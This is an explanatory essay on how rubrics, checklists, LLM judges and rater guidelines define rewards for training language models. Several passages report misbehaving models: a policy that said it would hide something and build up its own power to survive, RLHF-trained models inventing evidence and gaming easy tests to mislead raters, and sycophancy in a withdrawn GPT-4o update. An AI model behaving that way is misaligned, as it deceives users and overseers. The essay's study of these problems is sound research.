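|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula for the total bicarbonate required | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq (a unit of dose) over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 4 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 3 |
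| Interprets the patient's base deficit | Optional | 2 |
| Doesn't mention the risks of correcting too fast | Pitfall | −1 |

Most of these are *presence-based* criteria, which an answer meets by including something. An answer meets an *absence-based* criterion by leaving out something unwanted, such as a false claim. The pitfall penalises an omission, so it is presence-based despite its negative weight, and an answer avoids it by adding a sentence about risks. An answer could meet every criterion here, add a dangerous falsehood about a different drug and still get full marks.

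For training, the researchers replaced the weights with a fixed number for each category: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. This raised the weight of the pitfall above from a fifth of an essential criterion's weight in the written rubric to nine tenths in the reward.

### Adding up the criteria

The usual way to mark a rubric is to have the judge decide yes or no for each criterion and let a formula do the rest. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that allows for negative weights:

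$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion is true of the answer and 0 if not. The score is the sum of the absolute weights of the positive criteria met and the negative criteria avoided, divided by the sum of all the absolute weights, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues get the same effect in training by phrasing pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", and giving them positive weights.

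Suppose someone asks whether she can eat cooked rice left on the counter overnight. A short answer only tells her to throw it away. A longer one also explains why and gives some storage advice, but it wrongly adds that thorough reheating would make the rice safe. Bacteria in the rice can produce a toxin that survives heating.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises throwing the rice away | +5 | Yes | Yes |
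| Explains that bacteria multiply in rice at room temperature | +3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to store leftover rice | +2 | No | Yes |
| Claims that reheating would make the rice safe | −5 | No | Yes |
| **Score with all four criteria** | | 10/15 = 0.67 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| **Score without the negative criterion** | | 5/10 = 0.5 | 10/10 = 1 |

Without the negative criterion, the long answer gets a perfect score and the short one gets half marks, so training would push the policy towards answers like the long one. Adding the criterion makes the two tie, but most people would say the long answer is worse, since it might persuade her to eat the rice. For the short answer to score higher, the rubric's author has to penalize the false claim by more than the two extra points are worth together. With a penalty of −6, the short answer scores 0.69 and the long one 0.63.

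A blank answer scores 5/15 because it doesn't make the false claim. This inflates the average but matters little if training compares answers to the same question, since every answer that avoids the claim gets the same credit. A more serious limitation is that the author had to anticipate this particular falsehood. If the long answer had claimed instead that rinsing the rice makes it safe, it would have scored 1. A broader criterion, such as "contains any false claim", would cover both mistakes, but the judge would then have to identify which claims are false.

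The score also depends on how well the judge marks each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of a panel of three leading models. GPT-4o-mini, the inexpensive model that Gunjal and colleagues used as a judge, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. In science, it wrongly credited about 20% of all criteria and wrongly rejected about 4%. This imbalance is worrying because training reinforces whatever the judge wrongly credits. The best open model in the comparison, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel about 92% of the time in both fields.

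### Do rubrics train better models?

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several kinds of reward. In one experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, scored with the physicians' rubrics. In every rubric row below, the judge read the rubric and gave the whole answer a single mark.

| What the judge had when marking | Test score |
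|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a good reference answer produced most of the improvement, and turning that answer into a rubric added about four points. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer did no better than the reference answer alone. The rubrics apparently worked partly because they gave the judge expert knowledge it lacked. Training on the physicians' rubrics worked no better than training on model-written ones, even though physicians had also written the test criteria.

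Training with rubrics on the larger medical dataset raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to training with a judge that had no rubric or reference. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test, so some of the gain could reflect how that particular model grades. For models trained on scientific questions, the gain over the same kind of judge was smaller, up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. A single generic rubric for every question, with criteria such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

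The score was 37.2% with or without the pitfalls. Removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. These gaps may be partly noise, because what appears to be the same setup scored 35.9% in one experiment and 37.2% in another. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model-written pitfalls were too vague to be useful, since predicting how an answer will go wrong takes experience. The bicarbonate rubric fits this explanation, because its only pitfall largely repeats an earlier criterion about partial correction. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a carefully written negative criterion would work.

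Most requests to a chatbot don't come with a reference answer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) created checklists for grading answers to 130,000 requests from real conversations. Four small models of different sizes answered each request, and a larger model used their answers to list the ways a response could fail. It turned these into yes-or-no questions and gave each a weight from 0 to 100. The larger model also wrote checklists from the request alone, but these tended to repeat the request. Training on them gave smaller gains on one test of instruction-following and a slight loss on another.

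The judge scored each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. When software could check a requirement exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they also ran a small program and averaged its result with the judge's score. One request was to translate a greeting into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a good translation and a string of gibberish in several languages. The program that checked whether the text was Spanish also passed both. With the checklist, the judge gave the translation 95.2 and the gibberish 0.

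The researchers then picked the higher-scoring answer from each pair and trained the policy to favour it, using a method that needs no separate reward model. The table compares this approach with the same judge without a checklist, and with Skywork, a highly rated reward model. The first three tests measure whether a model follows specific instructions. The other two cover general requests, and their scores include a correction for style or length.

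| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Judge with a checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

With the checklist, the judge improved the policy on all five tests, whereas the same judge model without it made the policy worse on four. This is good evidence for the checklist, but the gain on IFEval is only 0.1 points under that test's strictest scoring.

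The paper's title is too strong, because Skywork did better than the checklists on both tests of general requests and at predicting which answers people prefer. The gap in predicting preferences was especially large on safety questions, where Skywork picked the preferred answer 93.0% of the time and the checklists picked it 71.4% of the time. A checklist based on a user's request mostly measures whether the answer did what the user wanted, which is the wrong test if the model should have refused.

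Both projects dealt with questions that have no simple answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that they are also useful where a key exists. In mathematics, checking only the final answer gives full marks to a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, whereas a rubric can penalise the faulty steps. The survey cites work in which combining rubrics with answer checking did better than either alone.

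### Point by point or as a whole

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of scoring answers with the same kind of rubric. In one, the judge marked each criterion separately and a formula added up the results. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark out of ten. Training with the second method produced the best models overall. A judge that gives a single mark can adjust the weight of each criterion to suit the case, and could put the short answer about rice well ahead of the long one. But the developer can no longer see exactly why an answer got a 7, or correct the weights if they are wrong.

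A judge can also check an answer point by point by splitting the answer itself into claims, as the judge for DR Tulu's citation reward did. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether this makes a judge more accurate. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate fully supported, partly supported or unsupported. A correct but incomplete answer counted as only partly supported.

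Zhang wrote four prompts. One told the judge to list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference. Another told it to list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covered each of them. A third asked for both lists, and the fourth asked for an overall judgement based on a short rubric. These are the results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers:

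| Judging method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's claims, one by one | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Whole answer | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Reference's claims, one by one | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Both sets of claims | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Half of the candidates were exact copies of the reference, which the judges nearly always accepted, so the differences come mainly from the incomplete ones. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of incomplete answers as incomplete when it checked the candidate's claims, compared with 87% when it checked the reference's claims. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be correct, so checking those claims doesn't lead the judge to what is missing.

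The pattern was different on TruthfulQA, where the bad candidates stated popular misconceptions. All the methods were at least 93% accurate. Checking the candidate's claims worked as well as judging the whole answer or slightly better, and the improvement was significant for two of the four judges Zhang tried. A false statement appears in the answer itself, so checking the answer's claims will find it.

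The ASQA result partly follows from how Zhang built the test. He made the incomplete answers by keeping only the first half of the expected items, so a judge that goes through the reference repeats almost exactly the check that defined the correct label. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers himself and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine. One candidate gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but not the date Congress passed it. The constructed label was "partly supported", but Zhang considered the answer good enough. Under his labels, the ranking reversed for all three judges. Checking the candidate's claims came first, with 54 or 55 correct out of 60, and checking the reference's claims came last, with 50 to 52.

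Those margins are tiny and rest on one person's labels, but the disagreement is about the task definition, which must specify whether a correct but incomplete answer is good enough. A rubric made from a reference answer works like Zhang's list of the reference's claims, so it should be good at finding omissions, but it will miss false additions unless somebody writes a criterion for them. Zhang tested only judging, and nobody has shown that the most accurate of these methods would also train the best policy.

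### Changing the wording

Zhang also rewrote the prompts to test whether the results depended on wording. On 50 ASQA answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% with each of three versions of the prompt for checking the candidate's claims, including one that explicitly asked about completeness. It scored between 88% and 94% with three versions of the whole-answer prompt. On 40 TruthfulQA answers, it scored 95% or 97.5% with all six prompts. The samples are small, but the results suggest that mentioning a quality in the prompt may help little if the procedure doesn't make the judge look for it.

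Adding examples to the prompt can lower the judge's agreement with people. When Lee and colleagues added rated pairs of summaries to the detailed prompt, agreement fell from 77.4% with no examples to 76.2% with one and 69.8% with eight. For harmlessness, however, two examples raised agreement by 1.5 points with the detailed prompt and 2.7 with the short one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judge could already handle the other tasks without examples, so adding them was a distraction.

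Judges can also be sensitive to details unrelated to the definition. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model switched to the other summary 18% of the time because it chose the same position again. The smallest did so 56% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases it chose whichever summary came second. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

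## Should a definition give rules or leave room for judgement?

The definitions described so far differ greatly in how much they leave to the rater's judgement. WebGPT's raters worked through seven steps with a fixed order of priorities, while InstructGPT's raters decided for themselves how much extra helpfulness could outweigh a small inaccuracy. Researchers disagree about which approach is better, partly because they want different things from the ratings.

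Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) name two of these aims in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In *prescriptive* rating, everyone applies a single belief set out in the guidelines. In *descriptive* rating, people report their own beliefs, as in a survey. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ratings, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset creators do neither properly, because they give raters too little guidance to apply one standard but don't set out to record a range of views either.

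### The case for rules

Röttger and colleagues split 60 people into three groups of 20, gave each group different instructions, and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
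| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa of 0.20 implies that the agreement rate of 73.9% was only about 7 points higher than chance alone would have given. Chance agreement was high because one label was much more common than the other.

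The short definition did no better than asking for a personal opinion. People who received it tended to disagree about the same posts as people who gave their own opinions, so they had probably fallen back on their own views. A one-sentence definition of harm probably won't give a developer consistent ratings.

High agreement among raters doesn't make a rule right, since 20 people can apply a bad rule consistently. But detailed rules make mistakes easier to find. If two raters disagree, either one of them misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can find out which. If she only asked for their opinions, she can't easily tell a careless answer from a sincere difference of view. Written rules also let outsiders see which belief the raters were told to apply, and object to it.

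*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind used separate rules to train Sparrow, a chat model with 70 billion parameters that could search the web. DeepMind broke "helpful, correct and harmless" down into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." A participant saw one rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then reported whether it had done so. In a different task, raters chose the best of several replies.

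The researchers trained one reward model on the choices between replies and another to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a conversation. Sparrow's training reward combined the first model's score with the second model's average score across the rules. Participants who tried to make the finished model break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

Because each rule had its own ratings, Glaese and colleagues could see where training had failed, which a single score for harm would have hidden. Sparrow broke most rules less often than the model it started from, but it didn't improve on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect their raters' well-being. Many of the people choosing between replies had also never worked with the rules, so they may have unknowingly rewarded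 replies that broke them.

The researchers also compared their specific rules with one general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". They collected 1,078 conversations and had two raters check each one against every rule. On a scale similar to kappa, agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general rule. Raters agreed more when the rules were specific, but they still disagreed substantially.

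The rules also made the ratings easier to learn from. A reward model that handled each rule separately had an 85% chance of giving a higher risk score to a conversation that broke a rule than to one that didn't. A model trained only on whether a conversation broke any rule had a 77% chance. With half the data, the rule-by-rule model still reached 81%. The two models also had different designs, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

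### What rules miss

Nobody can list every way an answer might go wrong. Participants tested Sparrow's general rule in 566 conversations, and at least 19 of these revealed harms that no specific rule covered, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. Glaese and colleagues suggest keeping a general rule to find harms that the specific rules miss.

The general rule also had gaps. Participants testing it rarely thought to ask for financial advice, even though their instructions listed it as an example of harm. Specific rules led people to test for problems they would otherwise have ignored.

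A model can also follow a rule in every answer and still defeat its purpose. Sparrow's rule against stereotypes forbids it from saying that women don't make good scientists, but it could follow that rule and still rarely mention a woman when people ask about notable scientists. On one set of ambiguous questions about people from different social groups, Sparrow's training raised a measure of stereotyped answers from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 is balanced and 1 means that every answer reinforces a stereotype. A looser definition probably wouldn't have prevented this, because raters would still have judged one conversation at a time, and the pattern appears only across many.

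Adding more rules can make each one count for less. One group of researchers used 23 rules and averaged a reply's scores across them, so a reply that certainly broke one rule and followed the rest would still score 22/23, or 0.96. They rescaled this average before using it in training, but a serious violation still counted the same as a trivial one. To choose among finished replies, they used a stricter formula that multiplies the 23 scores and takes the 23rd root. Even then, a reply that certainly followed 22 rules but had only a 1% chance of having followed the other would score 0.82, while a person using her own judgement could reject it.

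### Leaving the terms to raters

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach with an early assistant, largely letting crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) justifies this by arguing that human ratings are most valuable when people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. For example, most people can tell a tactful reply from a patronising one, but few could write rules that separate the two.

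Anthropic chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and conversation, and didn't remove them for disagreeing with its researchers. The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. OpenAI's raters had agreed with its researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons between summaries. Anthropic hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking.

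This can work if the disagreements are random. Suppose raters side with the researchers 63% of the time on a particular pair of answers. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the answer the researchers prefer still gets a reward 0.53 points higher than the other. If raters sided with them 77% of the time, the gap would be 1.21 points. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's reward model picked the better answer 86% of the time, while another research group had reported an average of 75% for people.

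Mistakes that many raters share don't cancel out this way. The researchers told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but the crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links. In its three most confident mistakes on the separate test, the reward model scored a sophisticated but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. A rule to open every link would have caught the broken ones and required very little judgement.

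About 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data. If they shared a preference for confident prose, the reward model would learn it.

### One general principle

Developers can leave terms undefined for a judge as well. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method used 16 principles to rate answers for harmlessness. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) later asked whether "do what's best for humanity" would be enough.

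The researchers first wrote specific principles against five traits, including a stated desire for power or self-preservation. A judge used these principles to compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learned from its choices. The judge then compared the same pairs using the general principles, so that only the wording of the principles changed, and a second reward model learned from those choices. The researchers tested both reward models on questions where one answer displayed a trait and the other didn't.

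The general principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones for some traits. They did worst on insistence on a separate identity, where the reward models scored the harmless answer higher nearly 60% of the time. This isn't surprising, because the link between that trait and the good of humanity isn't obvious. The general principles also seemed to work only for the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters.

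Kundu and colleagues next trained policies on human ratings of helpfulness together with a set of principles. One policy used the earlier list of principles about ordinary harms, such as toxic language and illegal advice. When the researchers asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, its answer was to hide the thing and build up its own power. Another policy used the general principles, and its answer was that it wouldn't deceive or harm anyone solely to survive. In ordinary conversations, crowdworkers found the second policy as helpful as the first and nearly as harmless.

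The comparison isn't quite fair, though it seems to show a broad principle catching what a specific list had missed. The judge applied the general principles to 97,706 questions designed to provoke traits like these, while the ratings based on the older list came from ordinary harmful requests. The "single principle" was also nine differently worded ones. Several mentioned whether an AI puts humanity's good above its own interests, which is close to a specific rule against self-preservation.

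The general principles had effects that nobody had written down. The researchers asked models trained on these principles whether they would say their country should welcome immigrants, and the models declined to give an opinion. None of the nine principles mentions political neutrality. Neutrality may be sensible for a chat model, but the developers discovered this behavior only after training.

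The model decides what "good for humanity" means, and its interpretation will vary with language, culture and era. Kundu and colleagues call this a "potentially huge problem". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares methods for training AI with legal reasoning, adds that a developer may have trouble detecting the resulting bias before releasing the model. Kundu and colleagues conclude that general principles can cover more cases, while specific ones give developers finer control. Their results support using both.

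### Examples can become rules

Developers who don't want to write many rules often give raters examples instead, but examples can narrow people's choices more than the developer intends. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions and other test items for language models that crowdworkers wrote after reading instructions with examples.

On average, 73% of a dataset's examples followed the same simple pattern of words, and so did about 61% of the items that crowdworkers wrote. In QUOREF, a reading comprehension test, about 36% of the examples and about 59% of the crowdworkers' questions asked for the name of a person or thing in much the same words. In another dataset, all three examples of questions about how long events last used "how long", and so did 88% of those questions in the test.

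The examples evidently shaped what people wrote, so these patterns were probably not just natural ways to ask the questions. When Parmar and colleagues compared instructions with and without examples for two of the datasets, the usual pattern was much less common without examples.

The effect carried over to the models. Smaller models trained only on items that followed the pattern averaged 55.9 on similar test items but 42.2 on the rest. The gap was smaller for larger models, which averaged 54.5 and 50.

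Examples may influence ratings less than they influence written questions, because a person choosing between two answers has less room to imitate. Still, if every good answer in a set of instructions is long and formal, raters could easily conclude that length and formality are part of the definition. Having more examples didn't reliably solve the problem in these datasets. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each person a different random sample of examples from a varied and growing collection.

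### Whose standard do the ratings express?

The choice between rules and judgement depends on why the developer wants a rater's opinion in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have:

- *Extension*: raters apply the designer's views to cases that she doesn't have time to judge herself.
- *Evidence*: raters help her find something out, either about a fact or about what a community believes.
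- *Authority*: raters decide, on behalf of the wider public, how the system should behave.

If raters are extending the designer's views, she can overrule them whenever she disagrees. If they are providing evidence, she should take their answers seriously because they may know something she doesn't. If they have authority, she should accept their decision even if she thinks they are wrong. Coyne argues that this authority requires a representative group, which he compares to a "mini-legislature", and a designer who has agreed to be bound by it.

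These roles call for different questions and different responses to disagreement. Suppose ten people rate an answer and seven say yes.

| Role of raters | Suitable question | What to do with a 7–3 split |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this fit company policy? | Treat the disagreement as error, and correct it if the designer disagrees with the majority |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is this true? | Usually follow the majority |
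| Evidence about a community | Would most people find this offensive? | Record 70%, because the split is part of the answer |
| Authority | Should the system be allowed to produce this? | Use a fair decision rule, such as a majority vote, and accept the result |

Taking the majority's answer makes sense for questions of fact if raters are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If each of three raters is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. This reasoning doesn't apply to offensiveness if the designer wants to know how opinion is divided, because recording a 7–3 split as a simple yes discards the minority's view.

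A designer who wants raters to extend her views can reasonably dismiss those who keep disagreeing with her. If she does the same when trying to measure public opinion, her results will reflect her own views instead. High agreement between raters is a good sign when they are extending her views or providing factual evidence, but it isn't something to aim for when she wants to know what a varied population thinks.

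Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were training the model on their own preferences. He classifies Anthropic's early assistant and Sparrow as evidence. That fits Anthropic's assistant but is doubtful for Sparrow, because DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules that the raters applied. Coyne says that designers extend their own views when they choose specific principles for Constitutional AI, and the same reasoning seems to apply to Sparrow's rules.

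Many instructions don't tell raters which role they have. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but they could have taken "harmless" to mean harmless by OpenAI's standards, their own or the public's. Coyne suggests such confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree. He doesn't test this, though it fits the low agreement Röttger and colleagues found among raters given a short definition.

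Coyne also worries about "responsibility laundering", in which a company claims to follow independent raters but keeps control of the results. If a company removes raters who disagree with it and then says the public chose the model's behaviour, it appears to share responsibility for any harm while still making the decisions.

His solution is to use different raters and instructions for different questions. The designer can decide whether a chat model should sound excited or neutral. People with relevant knowledge should judge whether a medication dose is correct, and a community should judge what it finds offensive. For politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, he recommends letting a representative group decide.

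This settles much of the argument about rules. Detailed rules suit a designer who has a view and wants other people to apply it. They are much less useful if she wants to find out what raters think, because raters who follow them give her view instead of their own. But somebody still has to decide how much tone, accuracy and offensiveness should each count in the final reward. Coyne replies that the designer can ask which of the three roles suits that decision too. This is reasonable, but it doesn't provide the weights.

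### When raters have no settled view

Asking raters for their own judgement assumes that they have one. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. It draws on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions showing that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

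In two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale, raters sometimes contradicted themselves. In PRISM, the same person's scores for very similar prompts and answers differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the same person's scores for very similar prompts differed by that much in 36% of cases. One PRISM rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

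Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 pairs of contradictory ratings of identical exchanges by likely cause. They attributed 25 pairs to people having no real preference and 14 to people forming a preference on the spot. Four seemed to come from confusion about the task, and only one from a real but unsettled view. The researchers selected these pairs because they were contradictory, so the figures don't show that most ratings are meaningless.

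Ghafouri and colleagues found that such mistakes leaned in one direction, so collecting thousands of ratings would not cancel them out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

That result may have a simpler explanation. Someone who scores almost everything above 90 can rarely contradict herself by 15 points, so removing inconsistent raters will tend to keep the lenient ones. The researchers also say they don't know whether removing or downweighting inconsistent raters would improve the reward model.

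Carelessness doesn't fully explain the contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that they persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and content of the prompts. Carelessness is still a very plausible explanation for the three scores given to "Hi there!" The 100-point scale may also be partly responsible, and direct comparisons between answers may be more stable. The researchers accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

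Some critics would accept the problem but propose a more sophisticated statistical model of rater error. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that no such model can recover a preference that never existed, and that a preference that depends on wording needs different treatment from a random error. They are less certain how common these problems are in the data companies use, and they say human ratings may become less important as developers find other ways to train models.

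A developer can test whether raters are consistent by showing them a small number of items twice, since checking every rating would be expensive. She can also let them say that they have no preference, because response patterns in surveys change dramatically when people can answer "I don't know". Repeating items won't reveal that raters interpret the definition differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will be consistent, and the developer will have to rewrite the definition to say which she wants.

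## How do models score well without answering well?

A bad answer can get a high score because it persuades the rater, because the judge misapplies the definition, or because the definition leaves something out. Suppose a user asks about a mole that has changed shape. A rater might believe a fluent but false explanation of why changing moles are harmless. A judge with a rubric might accept "see a doctor at some point" as meeting the criterion "tells the user to see a doctor within two weeks". If that is the only criterion, an answer that meets it but also suggests cutting the mole off at home gets full marks, even from a judge that makes no mistakes.

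Better raters and judges would catch the false explanation and the vague advice. Only a change to the rubric would catch the home surgery.

### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on ratings makes wrong answers harder to spot. The researchers used two models with 7 billion parameters each, both long since surpassed. In one task, the model got a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

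For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's ratings of answers with arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For the programs, the researchers first watched students check them and found that the students usually wrote two or three simple tests. So they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, although a correct program had to pass about 34. This reward matched the students' verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts matched one another.

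| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Raters approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of questions. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time after training.

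The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passages, and argued consistently for the wrong answer. Their faulty programs passed the students' simple tests, were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that examines a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

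The time limit explains part of the result. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and someone with half an hour would do better. The result for programs is also close to what the training rewarded, which was only passing easy tests. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying, because those ratings came from ordinary users with no connection to the task, and training on them still made wrong answers more convincing.

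### Answers that agree with the user

People may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for its source in helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its early assistant. The researchers described each pair of answers with 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors, with the other features held equal. Truthful answers were also more likely to win, so a reward model trained on these ratings learned to give higher scores for both truth and agreement.

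In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version.

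OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, according to the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). According to its longer account, OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

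Changing the weights in the reward can let a model score well without answering well, even if nobody edits the written definition. For example, a flattering answer that loses when thumbs-up ratings count for 20% of the reward may win when they count for 40%.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that defines how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But a user who presses thumbs-up hasn't agreed to apply the Model Spec, and may press it simply because the answer was pleasant.

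The tests before launch missed the problem. Automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company launched it because a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The trial with those users relied partly on thumbs-up counts, which had just become part of the reward, so it was a poor check on that signal. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 about using the same group of raters for training and evaluation.

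OpenAI later said that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. It called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights or a comparison with a model trained without the new signal. Its account makes it plausible that user feedback contributed, but does not show how much.

Later work suggests that ordinary preference data favours flattery less strongly and less consistently than the 2023 result might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's comparisons and Community Alignment, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The difference was often largest where agreeing was right, as it would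 be if a user said that antibiotics don't cure colds.

The same paper cites Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets. They also found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships. Small differences in ratings can still matter because training amplifies small differences in reward. But some sets of human ratings may not teach a model to flatter.

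### Credit that the panel rejects

Developers who use a judge with a rubric depend on the judge to apply each criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much a policy gains when the judge makes mistakes. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 scientific ones, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

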